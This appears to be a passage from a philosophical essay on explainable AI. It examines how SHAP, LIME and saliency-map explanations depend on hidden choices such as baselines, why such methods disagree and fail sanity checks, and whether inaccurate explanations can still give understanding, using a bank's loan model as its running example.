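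She could get part of the way there without a readable model. If the bank showed her the data it had used and she found a mistake, it could correct the mistake and run the model again to see whether her result changed. This tests one decision instead of thousands, and a right to demand it would be valuable. But it helps only when the data is wrong. Someone who thinks a model uses correct data unfairly needs to know how the model uses it. Under the three-rule model, a 22-year-old with two prior offences can see that she would have received the opposite prediction if she were 24 with the same record, and she can ask the court to justify the difference.

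## How an explanation method can itself be opaque

Suppose the bank approves the applicant with a steady income and a clean credit record, and its letter assigns 0.5 to her income and 0.5 to her record. These are her Shapley values when the baseline is someone with neither advantage, (0, 0). An analyst then changes the baseline to (0, 1), someone with an unsteady income and a clean record. The applicant and the baseline now have the same record, so revealing hers changes nothing, while revealing her income raises the output from 0 to 1. Her Shapley values become 1 for income and 0 for her record.

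Neither the model nor the applicant has changed, and both pairs of numbers are correct. The first pair divides up the difference between her result and that of someone with neither advantage. The second compares her with someone who has an equally clean record but an unsteady income, and who would be refused a loan. If the letter doesn't mention the baseline, she might take the second pair to mean that the bank ignores credit records, when she would have been refused without a clean one.

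An explanation method can be opaque to its reader in much the same way as a model. Rudin complained that an explanation may not match the model. These explanations do match it, but the applicant could still draw a false conclusion from them because she doesn't know how the bank produced them.

### What the reader may not know about the method

Creel applies her three kinds of transparency to the systems that scientists use, and discusses LIME only as a way to make such a system more transparent. But LIME and SHAP are programs too, so people can ask whether they are transparent in each of the three ways. This extends her analysis to explanation methods. It also extends it to people with no technical training, who receive many of the explanations, whereas Creel considers only skilled users.

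Functional transparency would mean knowing what rule produces the numbers. A chart may label both LIME coefficients and Shapley values "feature importance", although the former come from a line fitted near one case and the latter divide up a difference from a baseline. The method can be even harder to identify from a picture. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) compares four methods that use back-propagation to produce saliency maps. The simplest shows how sensitive the output is to each pixel. Another, layer-wise relevance propagation, splits the output into a sum with one term for each part of the input. A third, Integrated Gradients, compares the image with a reference image and, according to the paper, cannot explain an image by itself. A radiologist looking at a highlighted scan could not tell which of these methods had produced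 it.

Even specialists can overlook such details. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* and report their view that SHAP's values add up to the probability of the predicted class. The values actually add up to the difference between that probability and the baseline probability.

Structural transparency would mean knowing how the code carries out the rule, including its approximations. Krishna and colleagues applied Kernel SHAP to one dataset with 7 features and another with 20. Seven features have 128 possible subsets, so the program could go through all of them and calculate the Shapley values exactly. Twenty features have more than a million, and the researchers used 3,000 samples. The name Kernel SHAP therefore covered both an exact calculation and an estimate. Creel warns that programmers can make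 false assumptions about ready-made functions, such as Python's integration functions, which may return a number without doing the calculation the programmer expects. A programmer at the bank could similarly use a SHAP package without realising that it fills in unknown features as if they were independent of the known ones.

Run transparency would mean knowing the baseline, sample and random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) used for this particular explanation. SHAP usually starts from an average over a group of people, so its results depend on who is in the group. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common in the group, the approved applicant gets 0.375 for income and 0.375 for her record. Suppose instead that the analyst uses the bank's existing borrowers, of whom nine in ten have clean records and half have steady incomes, with no connection between the two.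 She gets 0.475 for income and only 0.075 for her record, because a clean record hardly distinguishes her from the group.

If the analyst draws the group at random, the seed also affects the applicant's values. With a group of one person, her values could be 0.5 and 0.5, 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 0 and 0, depending on who was drawn. A sensible analyst would use a larger group, which reduces this variation, but the applicant has no way of knowing how large the group was.

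### Opacity and infidelity

An explanation is opaque if its reader doesn't know how it was produced, and unfaithful if it doesn't match the model. It can be one without the other, as these explanations of the bank's model show.

| | The reader knows how the bank produced it | The reader does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the model | "With a bad credit record, you would not have got the loan", with a note that the bank reran the model to check | Values of 1 for income and 0 for record, with no mention of the baseline |
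| Does not match the model | The surrogate −0.25 + 0.5a + 0.5b, with a full account of how an analyst fitted it | A chart from an unnamed tool on which a steady income counts against the applicant |

Documentation would not correct the surrogate's false implication that a steady income always helps, although a reader who knew that the analyst had fitted a straight-line formula might doubt it. By contrast, a sentence about the baseline would be enough to explain the 1 and 0. The chart is wrong whatever its baseline, because a steady income never lowers the output of the bank's model, but the applicant can't rule out that the tool measures something she hasn't thought of.

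### The argument for a second black box

These examples suggest an argument against using explanations as a substitute for transparency:

1. The applicant can't follow the model, so the bank gives her an explanation.
2. To use the explanation, she has to know what it reports.
3. What it reports depends on choices she can't see, such as the baseline.
4. She therefore can't tell what it reports, and has a second black box to deal with as well as the first.

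(When Afroogh and colleagues say that explainable AI has itself become a black box, they mean the field's conflicting aims and terms rather than its algorithms.)

The second premise is true, but it only requires her to know about the choices in the method that would change her conclusion. She can ignore LIME's random seed if LIME used so many variants that another seed would have given almost the same coefficients. But she needs to know about a baseline that determines whether her record gets half the credit or none.

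The third premise is much more plausible for feature attributions than for counterfactuals. An attribution of 0.5 has no definite meaning to a loan applicant until she knows what the bank compared her with. A counterfactual also depends on a hidden choice, the measure of distance, but she can understand the statement that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000 without knowing that measure. The choice of measure has less effect on what that statement means than on which other counterfactuals are left out.

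So this is a good argument against unexplained attributions. How much it matters in practice depends on how often the hidden choices make a difference and whether people notice.

### When methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and finance companies in the United States. Twenty-two almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 said that the methods often disagreed. It bothered them when the methods picked out different top features, put them in a different order, or gave a feature opposite signs. They didn't mind the numbers being different, since 24 of them thought that numbers from different methods weren't directly comparable.

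The researchers turned these complaints into six measures. The simplest, *feature agreement*, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k.

Stricter measures also require a shared feature to have the same rank, the same sign, or both. The researchers then applied LIME, Kernel SHAP and four methods based on derivatives to models trained on tables, news text and photographs.

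One of the tables held 7 features of defendants, from which a neural network predicted whether COMPAS had rated each defendant high or low risk. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of features were negatively correlated for some defendants, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Feature agreement was somewhat better, but it could hardly have been low, because two lists of 5 features out of 7 must share at least 3, and lists drawn at random would share 71 per cent on average. On news articles, where each word is a feature, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words.

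For photographs, agreement between methods depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and Kernel SHAP both scored patches of the image, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. The correlation was 0.001 for Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages derivatives over noisy copies of an image) when both scored single pixels.

Random variation probably explains little of this, because the researchers either increased the number of samples until more made little difference or used far more than earlier work had recommended. They suggest that as models become more complex, the methods produce "differently false explanations". That may be true, but methods can also disagree when none is mistaken. For the approved applicant, the derivatives of the program that multiplies a by b are 1 and 1, the LIME coefficients were 0.67 and 0.67, and the Shapley values are either 0.5 and 0.5 or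 1 and 0. Two methods can even give opposite signs and both be right, because a credit score of 650 raises someone's chances compared with a score of 600 and lowers them compared with 700.

This is reassuring about the methods, but it doesn't help a reader who sees two lists of "the most important features" and doesn't know that they answer different questions. One of the data scientists had seen bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another, and thought the prediction could be trusted with the first explanation but not the second. That would be a mistake if the explanations differed only in their baseline.

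Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network to 25 people from universities and companies, and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 67 per cent of the disagreements where it was an option, and a method called Gradient × Input in 7 per cent. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third concerned which explanation better fitted their intuition.

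Intuition is a particularly bad guide to whether an explanation is faithful. People use explanations partly to find out whether a model has learned something strange, and if it has, the faithful explanation will probably look wrong. Someone choosing by intuition between two explanations of the wolf and husky classifier would probably have picked the one that highlighted the animal over the one that highlighted the snow.

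According to the paper, 86 per cent of responses showed that practitioners either used arbitrary rules of thumb or didn't know how to resolve disagreements. This figure appears to come from the 14 people who said they had met the problem in their own work. Seven had a personal rule, five had no answer, and two suggested measuring fidelity. The sample is too small to estimate how common each response is, but it does show that some experienced users have no good way to choose.

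### Similar cases with different explanations

A single method can also give very different explanations for almost identical inputs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured this by searching near an input x for another input x′ that maximises

‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖,

where e(x) is the list of attributions for x. The top of the fraction is the size of the change in the explanation, and the bottom is the size of the change in the input. A large result means that a small change to the input can greatly change the explanation.

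In one example, an image classifier gave a probability of 0.7308 that a photograph of a bull mastiff showed that breed. After a barely visible change to the photograph, the probability was 0.7307, but the saliency map looked completely different. The researchers had searched for the worst change they could find, so this result is not typical. But when they added random noise to pictures of handwritten digits, the explanations again varied considerably while the predicted probabilities barely changed. LIME was among the least stable methods, though both LIME and SHAP were stable on a simple linear classifier.

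An unstable explanation can still be correct, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola themselves ask whether an explanation should be stable when the model isn't. *ExSum* (2022) describes a decision tree that first checks whether a certain feature is above or below 3. Two cases with values of 2.99 and 3.01 go down different branches, which may use completely different features, in which case a correct explanation would have to change abruptly between them. The two branches could still end in the same prediction, so the nearly identical probabilities for the bull mastiff don't prove that the network processed the two images in the same way.

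*Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) proves that explanations tend to be steadier for models whose output changes smoothly around an input, and tests this on simulated and real data. This supports the idea that some of the instability in explanations comes from the model.

The analyst's settings matter as well. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) contains a proof that SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME can't be arbitrarily unstable. The ratio above can never exceed

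G / 2σ,

where G is the steepest slope of the model's output and σ is the width of the random changes that the method makes to the input. Doubling σ therefore halves the limit. An analyst who wants steadier explanations can widen the neighbourhood, but each explanation then describes the model's average behaviour over a wider range of cases and less of what happens near the applicant's own.

A bank might refuse two neighbours with nearly the same finances and give them different reasons. The model may have treated them differently, or the explanation method may have been unstable. If the reasons match, the model may have treated them alike, or the analyst may have chosen a large kernel width σ. Someone at the bank could investigate by rerunning the method with different settings, but the neighbours can't.

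### Data scientists who misread the charts

People who build models for a living ought to find these methods less opaque than bank customers do. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested this with two popular software packages. One was SHAP, applied to a model made of many decision trees. The other displayed a generalized additive model (GAM), an interpretable model whose charts show what it actually computes. Both models used US census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 in 1994, and they were about equally accurate.

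The researchers planted faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of one in ten high earners to 38, so that the models' predictions jumped at that age. They then watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use one of the packages to explore the data and a model. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems they were meant to uncover, and only 4 of the 11 noticed the one involving age. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant, who was using the GAM, saw the jump at 38, didn't know why it was there and decided that it "makes sense". Another hadn't fully grasped what SHAP values were but reasoned that a popular tool must be showing them for a reason.

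Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Those who saw SHAP's charts answered factual questions about them less accurately than those who saw the GAM's, and found the task more tiring. The researchers also gave about half the participants fake charts, with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants rated the explanations as no less reasonable than people who saw real charts did. Something did seem wrong to them, because they had less confidence in the model, but few people in either group voiced suspicion about the tools, and most thought the model was ready to use.

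If data scientists can't tell a real explanation from a scrambled one, a loan applicant probably can't either. But users of the GAM in the survey also misread its charts and accepted fake ones, so post-hoc explanations don't seem to be the whole problem. The comparison between the packages is also imperfect, because their charts differ in design as well as content. The opacity of SHAP may even have helped one participant, who couldn't work out how it calculated its scores, became sceptical and stopped relying on it. That was a better response than trusting it because it was popular.

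The later evidence is more discouraging. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled experiment with 119 practitioners. Unlike the earlier study, it included a group with no interpretability tool. People given static charts from SHAP or a GAM spent a fifth as much time on the task as that group, and their answers about the data and the model were 17 per cent less accurate. Interactive tools did not help either. The researchers think that people stop looking once they have an answer that seems good enough, and that a plausible chart gives them one sooner.

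They also found that participants who understood their tools better did not perform better on the task. This finding is exploratory and needs confirmation, but it complicates the argument about the second black box. Opacity can explain why someone misunderstands an explanation. If people also make mistakes with tools they understand, removing the opacity may not be enough.

### Short algorithms and trusted instruments

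Defenders of these methods can reply that "black box" is a great exaggeration. Nobody knows what rule a large neural network has learned, whereas the rules behind LIME and SHAP are short and public. In Müller's terms, their opacity is usually shallow, because somebody at the bank could look up the baseline that the applicant doesn't know. The bank could also record the name and version of the method, the baseline or sample, the number of random variants and the seed, so that an auditor with access to the model could repeat the calculation.

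This reply is largely right, and it means that the second black box is much smaller than the first. It also shows that good practice would be to give the applicant an explanation she can understand without knowing what a Shapley value is. Instead of sending her a 1 and a 0, the bank could write, "Compared with someone whose credit record was as clean as yours but whose income was unsteady, you got the loan because of your income."

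But making information available doesn't guarantee that people will use it. Participants in Kaur and colleagues' first study had a printed tutorial that outlined the mathematics and explained the charts, but most were still confused about the values. Documentation is therefore more likely to help an auditor, who has a reason to study it, than an applicant. It also has to cover details that look trivial. Mattioli and colleagues argue that seemingly small technical changes to a method can alter its underlying assumptions about what an explanation is, as when one saliency method needs a reference image and another doesn't.

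A second reply is that people trust many instruments without understanding them. Few patients know how a digital thermometer works, and they don't need to, because the manufacturer has calibrated it. Mattioli and colleagues, citing Wittgenstein, remark that a tool needs no justification as long as its use is justified. They are discussing AI systems, but the remark could also apply to explanation methods. If SHAP had a good record of giving correct answers, the applicant could rely on it without knowing its formula.

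The instrument reply can show that the applicant doesn't need to know how the code works, which is structural transparency, but she still needs to know what the number measures. A patient who reads 39 on a thermometer doesn't know how the sensor works, but she does know that the number is in degrees Celsius. If she didn't know whether it was Celsius or Fahrenheit, she couldn't tell a fever from dangerous hypothermia, however well the thermometer was calibrated. An applicant who is given an attribution without its baseline has the same problem.

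Calibration also requires cases with known answers, which are harder to find for explanations than for temperatures. Creel makes a related point about scientific computing. She accepts that a system's record of success matters, but argues that people still need to see how it works because there is often no independent way to check a result.

*InstaSHAP* (2025) proposes a partial substitute for calibration. Before trusting SHAP on a dataset, an analyst trains a GAM on the same data. If the GAM easily matches the black box's accuracy or its predictions, the analyst can generally trust SHAP's explanations on that dataset. If it can't, the analyst should be wary, because the black box probably relies on combinations of features. This check is useful and takes fairly little computation.

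However, the test could give false reassurance. The additive surrogate matches all of the bank's loan decisions, so SHAP would pass a test that compared only decisions, even though the Shapley values don't show that neither advantage helps without the other. SHAP also does best on the test when it is least needed, because if a GAM is as accurate as the black box, the bank could make its decisions with the GAM, as Rudin recommends, and would not need post hoc explanations.

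### Does explaining the explainer start a regress?

The applicant's need for an explanation of her explanation could lead to an endless series of explanations if each came from another procedure that approximated the previous one from outside and depended on more hidden choices.

But people can explain SHAP without fitting a second model to its behaviour, because its designers wrote the rule down and anyone who understands it can state what it does. The sentence comparing the applicant with someone whose income was unsteady gives her no further number to decode. She may reasonably ask why the bank chose that comparison, and a person at the bank can answer by saying what it was meant to show.

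Different people can stop asking questions at different points. The applicant can stop once she understands the comparison and knows what it leaves out. An auditor would also want the code, the sample and the seed, and could stop after repeating the calculation and getting the same numbers. The model that produced the decision remains as hard for both of them to follow as before.

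## Whether an explanation can be checked against the model

Calibrating an explanation method, as a manufacturer calibrates a thermometer, requires a model whose correct explanation is already known. Nobody has the correct explanation of a large neural network, which is why people want the method. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) calls this the ground-truth problem.

Some explanations are easier to check than others. The bank can check a counterfactual by rerunning the model with the changed inputs. Recalculating a Shapley value confirms only the arithmetic, not that the number means what the applicant thinks it means. Saliency maps are even harder to check, because people disagree about what it means for a pixel to be important.

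Researchers have therefore looked for indirect tests. Löfström and colleagues reviewed 15 surveys and found eleven kinds of criteria, including fidelity, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model, but no threshold for an acceptable score on any of them. Without a threshold, a researcher can report that one method scores higher than another, but not that either method's explanations are good enough to give to a patient or a defendant.

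### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a minimal test. If a saliency map explains a network, it should change when the network does. In one version of the test, they replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, until every layer was random. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a handwritten 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only guess the labels of new images, so a map that looks the same for it as for a properly trained network can't explain how the trained one recognises a 3.

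Maps made from plain derivatives changed substantially in both tests, as did those from GradCAM, which highlights the regions that matter to a late layer of the network. Guided Backprop discards negative derivatives as it works backwards through the network. Its maps are sharper, but they barely changed even when every weight was random. They also looked very much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a model. This supports Rudin's complaint that saliency maps tend to highlight edges.

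Integrated Gradients still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised several parts of the network, although its division of pixels into those for and against the label had changed almost immediately. Someone looking only at the bright areas could easily have missed this change.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that the test can fault a method unfairly. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit, so a random network's map might highlight it, just as a correct map of the trained network would. They designed tasks in which the two maps ought to differ. For one, they joined photographs from two groups of objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group. The network could only do well by using the espresso, so a correct map should highlight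 that half. A random network's maps highlighted both halves, and the trained network's maps highlighted the espresso. This was true of both plain derivatives and Guided Backprop, so Guided Backprop, which had failed the 2018 test, did depend on the model.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) raises two more objections. First, maps score well on the test if they look different after randomisation, so pure noise gets an excellent score. Derivatives in deep networks resemble noise, which may be partly why they did so well. Second, randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the output can't depend on it, so a correct map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. But a correct map gets a worse score for staying the same. When Binder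 and colleagues instead blurred parts of the image and observed how the output changed, Guided Backprop did better than plain derivatives, the reverse of the 2018 result.

Researchers still use the test. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends it to networks that locate objects, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to the maps of a new image classifier. This is reasonable if they treat it as a minimum requirement. The test is like moving a thermometer between two baths of water to see whether the reading changes. If it doesn't, the thermometer may be stuck, or the baths may be equally warm. The reading may also change only because the thermometer is showing random numbers.

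### Different models with the same attribution

A saliency map or a list of attributions could also be judged by whether it helps people answer questions about the model. If an applicant's time in her job gets a positive attribution, she will probably conclude that staying longer would raise her score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some of the most popular methods do not justify this kind of conclusion.

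Suppose two banks score applicants only on years in their current job. Both give 0.3 to someone who has just started and 0.6 to someone with five years. At the first bank the score rises steadily with time, while at the second it peaks after four years and is falling by the fifth. If the baseline is a new starter, the attribution for five years has to be 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 at both banks, because only one feature can account for the difference. Another year in the job would raise the applicant's score at the first bank and lower it at the second, but she cannot tell from the 0.3 which bank she is dealing with.

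The general result covers every feature attribution method that is both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. The result covers SHAP and Integrated Gradients, but not LIME or plain derivatives.

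The setting must also meet two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary around the applicant's value, and the baseline must include values outside the range she is asking about. Second, the possible models must be varied enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with straight-line pieces elsewhere, as neural networks of moderate size can.

Bilodeau and colleagues then imagine a user who has to decide between two kinds of model, such as one whose output rises near the applicant and one whose output falls. The user sees only the attributions. Let *specificity* be the chance of recognising a model of the first kind and *sensitivity* the chance of recognising one of the second, each for whichever model of that kind is hardest to recognise. The theorem is that

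specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Someone who ignores the attributions and tosses a coin gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which is what "no better than random guessing" refers to.

This is a guarantee about the worst case, so SHAP may be right more than half the time about the models banks actually use. A user who already knows that the score never falls with time in a job can rule out the second bank. The researchers also tested more ordinary cases. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tables and three collections of images, then used the explanations to judge whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain derivatives did much better on some of the tables, but not reliably, and no method did much better than guessing about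 single pixels.

These results show that a comparison with a possibly distant baseline is a poor guide to how the model treats applicants similar to the one in question, which is often what people want to know. They don't show that Shapley values are miscalculated. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that interpreted near-zero Shapley values as meaning that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem covers continuous features, whereas a trial either applies a criterion or doesn't. But the same mistake is possible with yes-or-no features, as when the approved applicant's clean record got an attribution of 0 even though she needed it to be approved.

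The theorem leaves several options open. Most attribution methods describe a linear model correctly, and derivatives are reliable about sufficiently small changes. For larger changes, anyone with access to the model can try them. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether changing one feature by up to δ can move the output by ε or more, and the output can't change faster than some known rate L. If she tries n random values, she never raises a false alarm, and her chance of detecting a real effect is at least

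1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five tries give her a 92 per cent chance. The number needed rises steeply when features have to change together. For ten of them, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for a 90 per cent chance. A hospital testing its own model can do that many, but a patient can't do it at all.

### Rebuilding predictions from explanations

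Selbæk and Hammer reason that if an explanation describes how a model uses its features, it should be possible to predict the model's outputs from it. They therefore rebuilt the predictions by adding up one curve of effects per feature. Their test fits only a constant, so a good score can't come from a second model filling in what the explanations left out.

They first checked that the test responds to what the explanations contain. Shuffling each curve, so that the effect of a low income might be attached to a high one, reduced SHAP's score from 0.80 to −0.42. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and a negative score is worse than always predicting the model's average output.

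The best method depended on whether the features were related. Besides SHAP and LIME, the comparison included partial dependence plots, which show the model's average output when one feature is set to a given value for everybody. On the five synthetic datasets with independent features, partial dependence beat SHAP every time, but only by about 0.005. On the 13 real datasets, whose features are related, SHAP won on 12 and led by 0.096 on average. Partial dependence is less reliable when features are related because it runs the model on combinations of values that rarely occur.

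The type of model mattered too. On a synthetic dataset with a correlation of 0.85 between features, partial dependence scored 0.91 for a random forest but only 0.54 for a neural network. Selbæk and Hammer suspect that neural networks give more extreme outputs for unrealistic cases, but they didn't test this. They also left out one real dataset because partial dependence failed so badly on one of its models that the result dominated the averages. An analyst therefore can't pick the most faithful method from a general ranking without considering the data and the model.

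The same study tested the metrics that researchers use to judge explanations. Selbæk and Hammer damaged explanations by adding noise to their curves or shuffling them, and recorded how often each metric gave the original the better score. Choosing at random would give 50 per cent.

| Metric | What it measures | Moderate noise | Shuffled curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Whether replacing features changes the output as their attributions imply | 94% | 99.8% |
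| Rebuilt predictions | Whether the explanations reproduce the model's outputs | 93% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | How much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly | 96% | 96% |
| Infidelity | The gap between implied and actual effects of small changes | 76% | 35% |
| Sparseness | How far a few features get most of the credit | 37% | 29% |
| Complexity | How widely the credit is spread | 34% | 28% |

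Sparseness and complexity are not meant to measure fidelity, so their low scores are not very surprising. An explanation can attribute a prediction entirely to one feature and still pick the wrong feature. The failure of infidelity is more worrying, because this metric is supposed to detect explanations that don't match the model, yet it gave the shuffled version a better score about two times in three. Selbæk and Hammer attribute this to shuffling, which moves the effects to the wrong values without changing their sizes. They admit that damaging curves may favour their own metric, which works with curves, though it still did no better than faithfulness correlation. Even allowing for that bias, a fidelity metric should not score a shuffled explanation above the original. They also cite a 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues in which several fidelity metrics gave wrong scores even on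 transparent models, where the researchers knew the right answer.

### Evidence in favour of post-hoc explanations

Selbæk and Hammer's other main result supports post-hoc methods. They tested the rebuilt predictions against real outcomes, measuring how often a randomly chosen positive case scored higher than a randomly chosen negative one. On average, this happened 91.7 per cent of the time with the black boxes and 89.5 per cent with the predictions rebuilt from SHAP. The figure for an additive model trained directly on the outcomes was 90.0 per cent. They conclude that the evidence leans against Rudin, because a bank could keep the more accurate black box and its explanations would convey nearly as much as an interpretable model would.

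This is a good reply to anyone who thinks post-hoc explanations are mostly noise, but a weaker reply to Rudin. By the same figures, a bank that used the additive model would lose only 1.7 percentage points and would have no post-hoc explanations to check. SHAP's rebuilt predictions can also predict outcomes well without matching the model. They left about a fifth of the variation in the black boxes' outputs unexplained, and some applicants may have been refused because of something the explanations left out. Selbæk and Hammer themselves say that fidelity scores can't show whether people can contest a decision, and that an explanation spread over forty features could do well on their test and still be useless to a reader.

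### Whether agreement is evidence

Schuster and Boge propose a way to judge explanations without knowing the correct one. First, each method should give similar explanations for similar cases or models, and different explanations for clearly different ones. Second, methods that meet this requirement and have the same goal should agree about the case in question, and should agree less readily about cases that differ. The idea comes from the biologist Richard Levins, who wrote that "truth is the intersection of independent lies". If several methods with different weaknesses give the same answer, it is less likely that one method's weakness produced it.

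Requiring different explanations for different cases is better than testing only for stability. A method that gave every applicant the same three reasons would be perfectly stable and get a perfect score for max-sensitivity. But it would fail Schuster and Boge's requirement, as would Rudin's nearly identical maps for a husky and a flute.

But agreement is good evidence only if wrong explanations would be unlikely to agree, and the popular methods aren't very independent of each other. Kernel SHAP is LIME's procedure with different weights, and both describe the model as a sum. Derivatives, LIME and SHAP can all give equal credit to the approved bank applicant's income and her record. A reader who trusted them because they agree would still misunderstand the rule. Schuster and Boge accept that every method may give the same wrong explanation.

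Requiring similar explanations for similar models can also conflict with faithfulness. Suppose a bank's data includes both annual income and monthly salary, which nearly always rise and fall together. Two models could make almost the same decisions, one relying on income and the other on salary. Giving the same explanation for both would then be wrong about at least one. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves in general that when features are this closely related, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. An analyst could avoid the conflict by reporting income and salary as tied, which is less informative but more honest about what can be distinguished from the data.

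Failing Schuster and Boge's requirements is a reason to investigate an explanation, but it doesn't prove the explanation wrong. Two methods may address different questions, and a model may really treat similar applicants differently. Passing the requirements is weaker evidence that an explanation is right than it may seem, and nobody yet knows how weak. Schuster and Boge present no experiments of their own, but they suggest using benchmarks with known answers to measure how often explanations that pass are right. Yona and Greenfeld's joined photographs show how to build such a benchmark, although a method that finds the espresso in those photographs might still fail on a network trained to read X-rays.

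## Whether inaccurate explanations can still help people

No test yet shows that an explanation of a large neural network is correct, and Rudin argues that such explanations must be wrong somewhere. Some philosophers reply that this need not make them useless, because scientists also explain things with models they know to be false. Their usual example is the ideal gas law,

PV = nRT,

which relates the pressure P and volume V of a gas to its amount n and temperature T, with R a constant. The law treats molecules as if they took up almost no room and never attracted one another. No gas is like that, but someone who learns the law at school understands gases better than before.

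### The defence from scientific models

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, states the case against post-hoc explanations as an argument with three premises:

1. The model that provides the explanation computes a different function from the black box.
2. It sometimes gives different outputs from the black box.
3. A model with both of these faults probably doesn't give people much understanding of the black box.

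He accepts the first two and rejects the third, because the gas law both misdescribes how molecules behave and makes wrong predictions at high pressure. Philosophers call a deliberate falsehood of this kind an *idealisation*, and Fleisher thinks the falsehoods in a LIME explanation can serve the same three purposes as those in science.

An inaccurate explanation can help people by making a model simple enough to follow and by marking what doesn't matter. The ideal gas law, for example, sets the forces between molecules to zero, which shows physicists that they can ignore those forces at low pressure. LIME similarly greys out the parts of a photograph that made little difference to the model's label.

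The third job is to isolate one pattern among many. Vampire bats share blood with others that have failed to feed, and biologists use a model of repeated exchanges between two bats to explain how this could evolve. The model leaves out the effects of chance and sexual reproduction by assuming an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Both affect how bats evolve, but leaving them out makes it easier to see how sharing benefits the bats in the long run. Likewise, LIME leaves out what would happen if an applicant's circumstances changed drastically, so that she can see the effect of the small changes she is more likely to make.

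The experiment with wolves and huskies supports Fleisher. LIME's linear model adds up scores for patches of a photograph, which the classifier did not do. Yet most of the students who saw LIME's explanations, with the animals greyed out, realised that the classifier was using the snow. This refutes the claim that an explanation must reproduce a model's computation to be useful.

Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, reaches a similar view by separating explanation from understanding. Philosophers of science have traditionally required explanations to be true, which he thinks is impossible for black boxes, but the standard for understanding is less demanding. An engineer can use Newton's physics to understand why a bridge collapsed, even though the theory is strictly false. An underground map helps passengers understand the network better by distorting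 distances and the routes of tunnels.

The map still has to show the right stations, lines and interchanges. Some philosophers of science go further and argue that only the true parts of an idealised model provide understanding, while the false parts merely make it convenient. Whether or not they are right, a loan applicant needs the explanation to be accurate about whatever she is going to rely on.

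### Where the comparison with the gas law fails

The ideal gas law is a simple, inaccurate model that leaves out interactions between molecules, but at low pressure these have almost no effect. A linear explanation of the bank's loan model is also simple and inaccurate, but it leaves out the interaction between income and credit record. It therefore misses the bank's rule that a high income and a good credit record count only when an applicant has both.

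A physicist can also find out when the omission starts to matter. The van der Waals equation,

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT,

corrects the gas law for the attraction between molecules (a) and the room they take up (b). When a small amount of gas fills a large volume, both corrections almost vanish and the equation turns back into the simple law. Nobody can usually do this for a large neural network, because there is no readable equation that turns into the linear explanation under stated conditions.

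Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, compares the gas law with a less successful idealisation. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution that, to save computation, assumed nitrogen spread only 5 kilometres from roads but much further from farms. This assumption put too much of the blame on farms and was later removed. Simplicity alone therefore can't justify a falsehood. On the theory of idealisation Sullivan adopts, a model may distort only what makes no difference to the result.

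She suggests ways to turn this into a test. One is to check that the explanation gives the same output as the black box for every input. She cites a study in which the best method agreed with the black box only about 85 per cent of the time. Another is to remove whatever the explanation treats as irrelevant and see whether the decision stays the same:

b(X − Y) = b(X),

where b is the black box, X is the full set of features and Y is any group of features that the explanation treats as irrelevant. Sullivan knows of no experiment that applies this second test to explanation methods.

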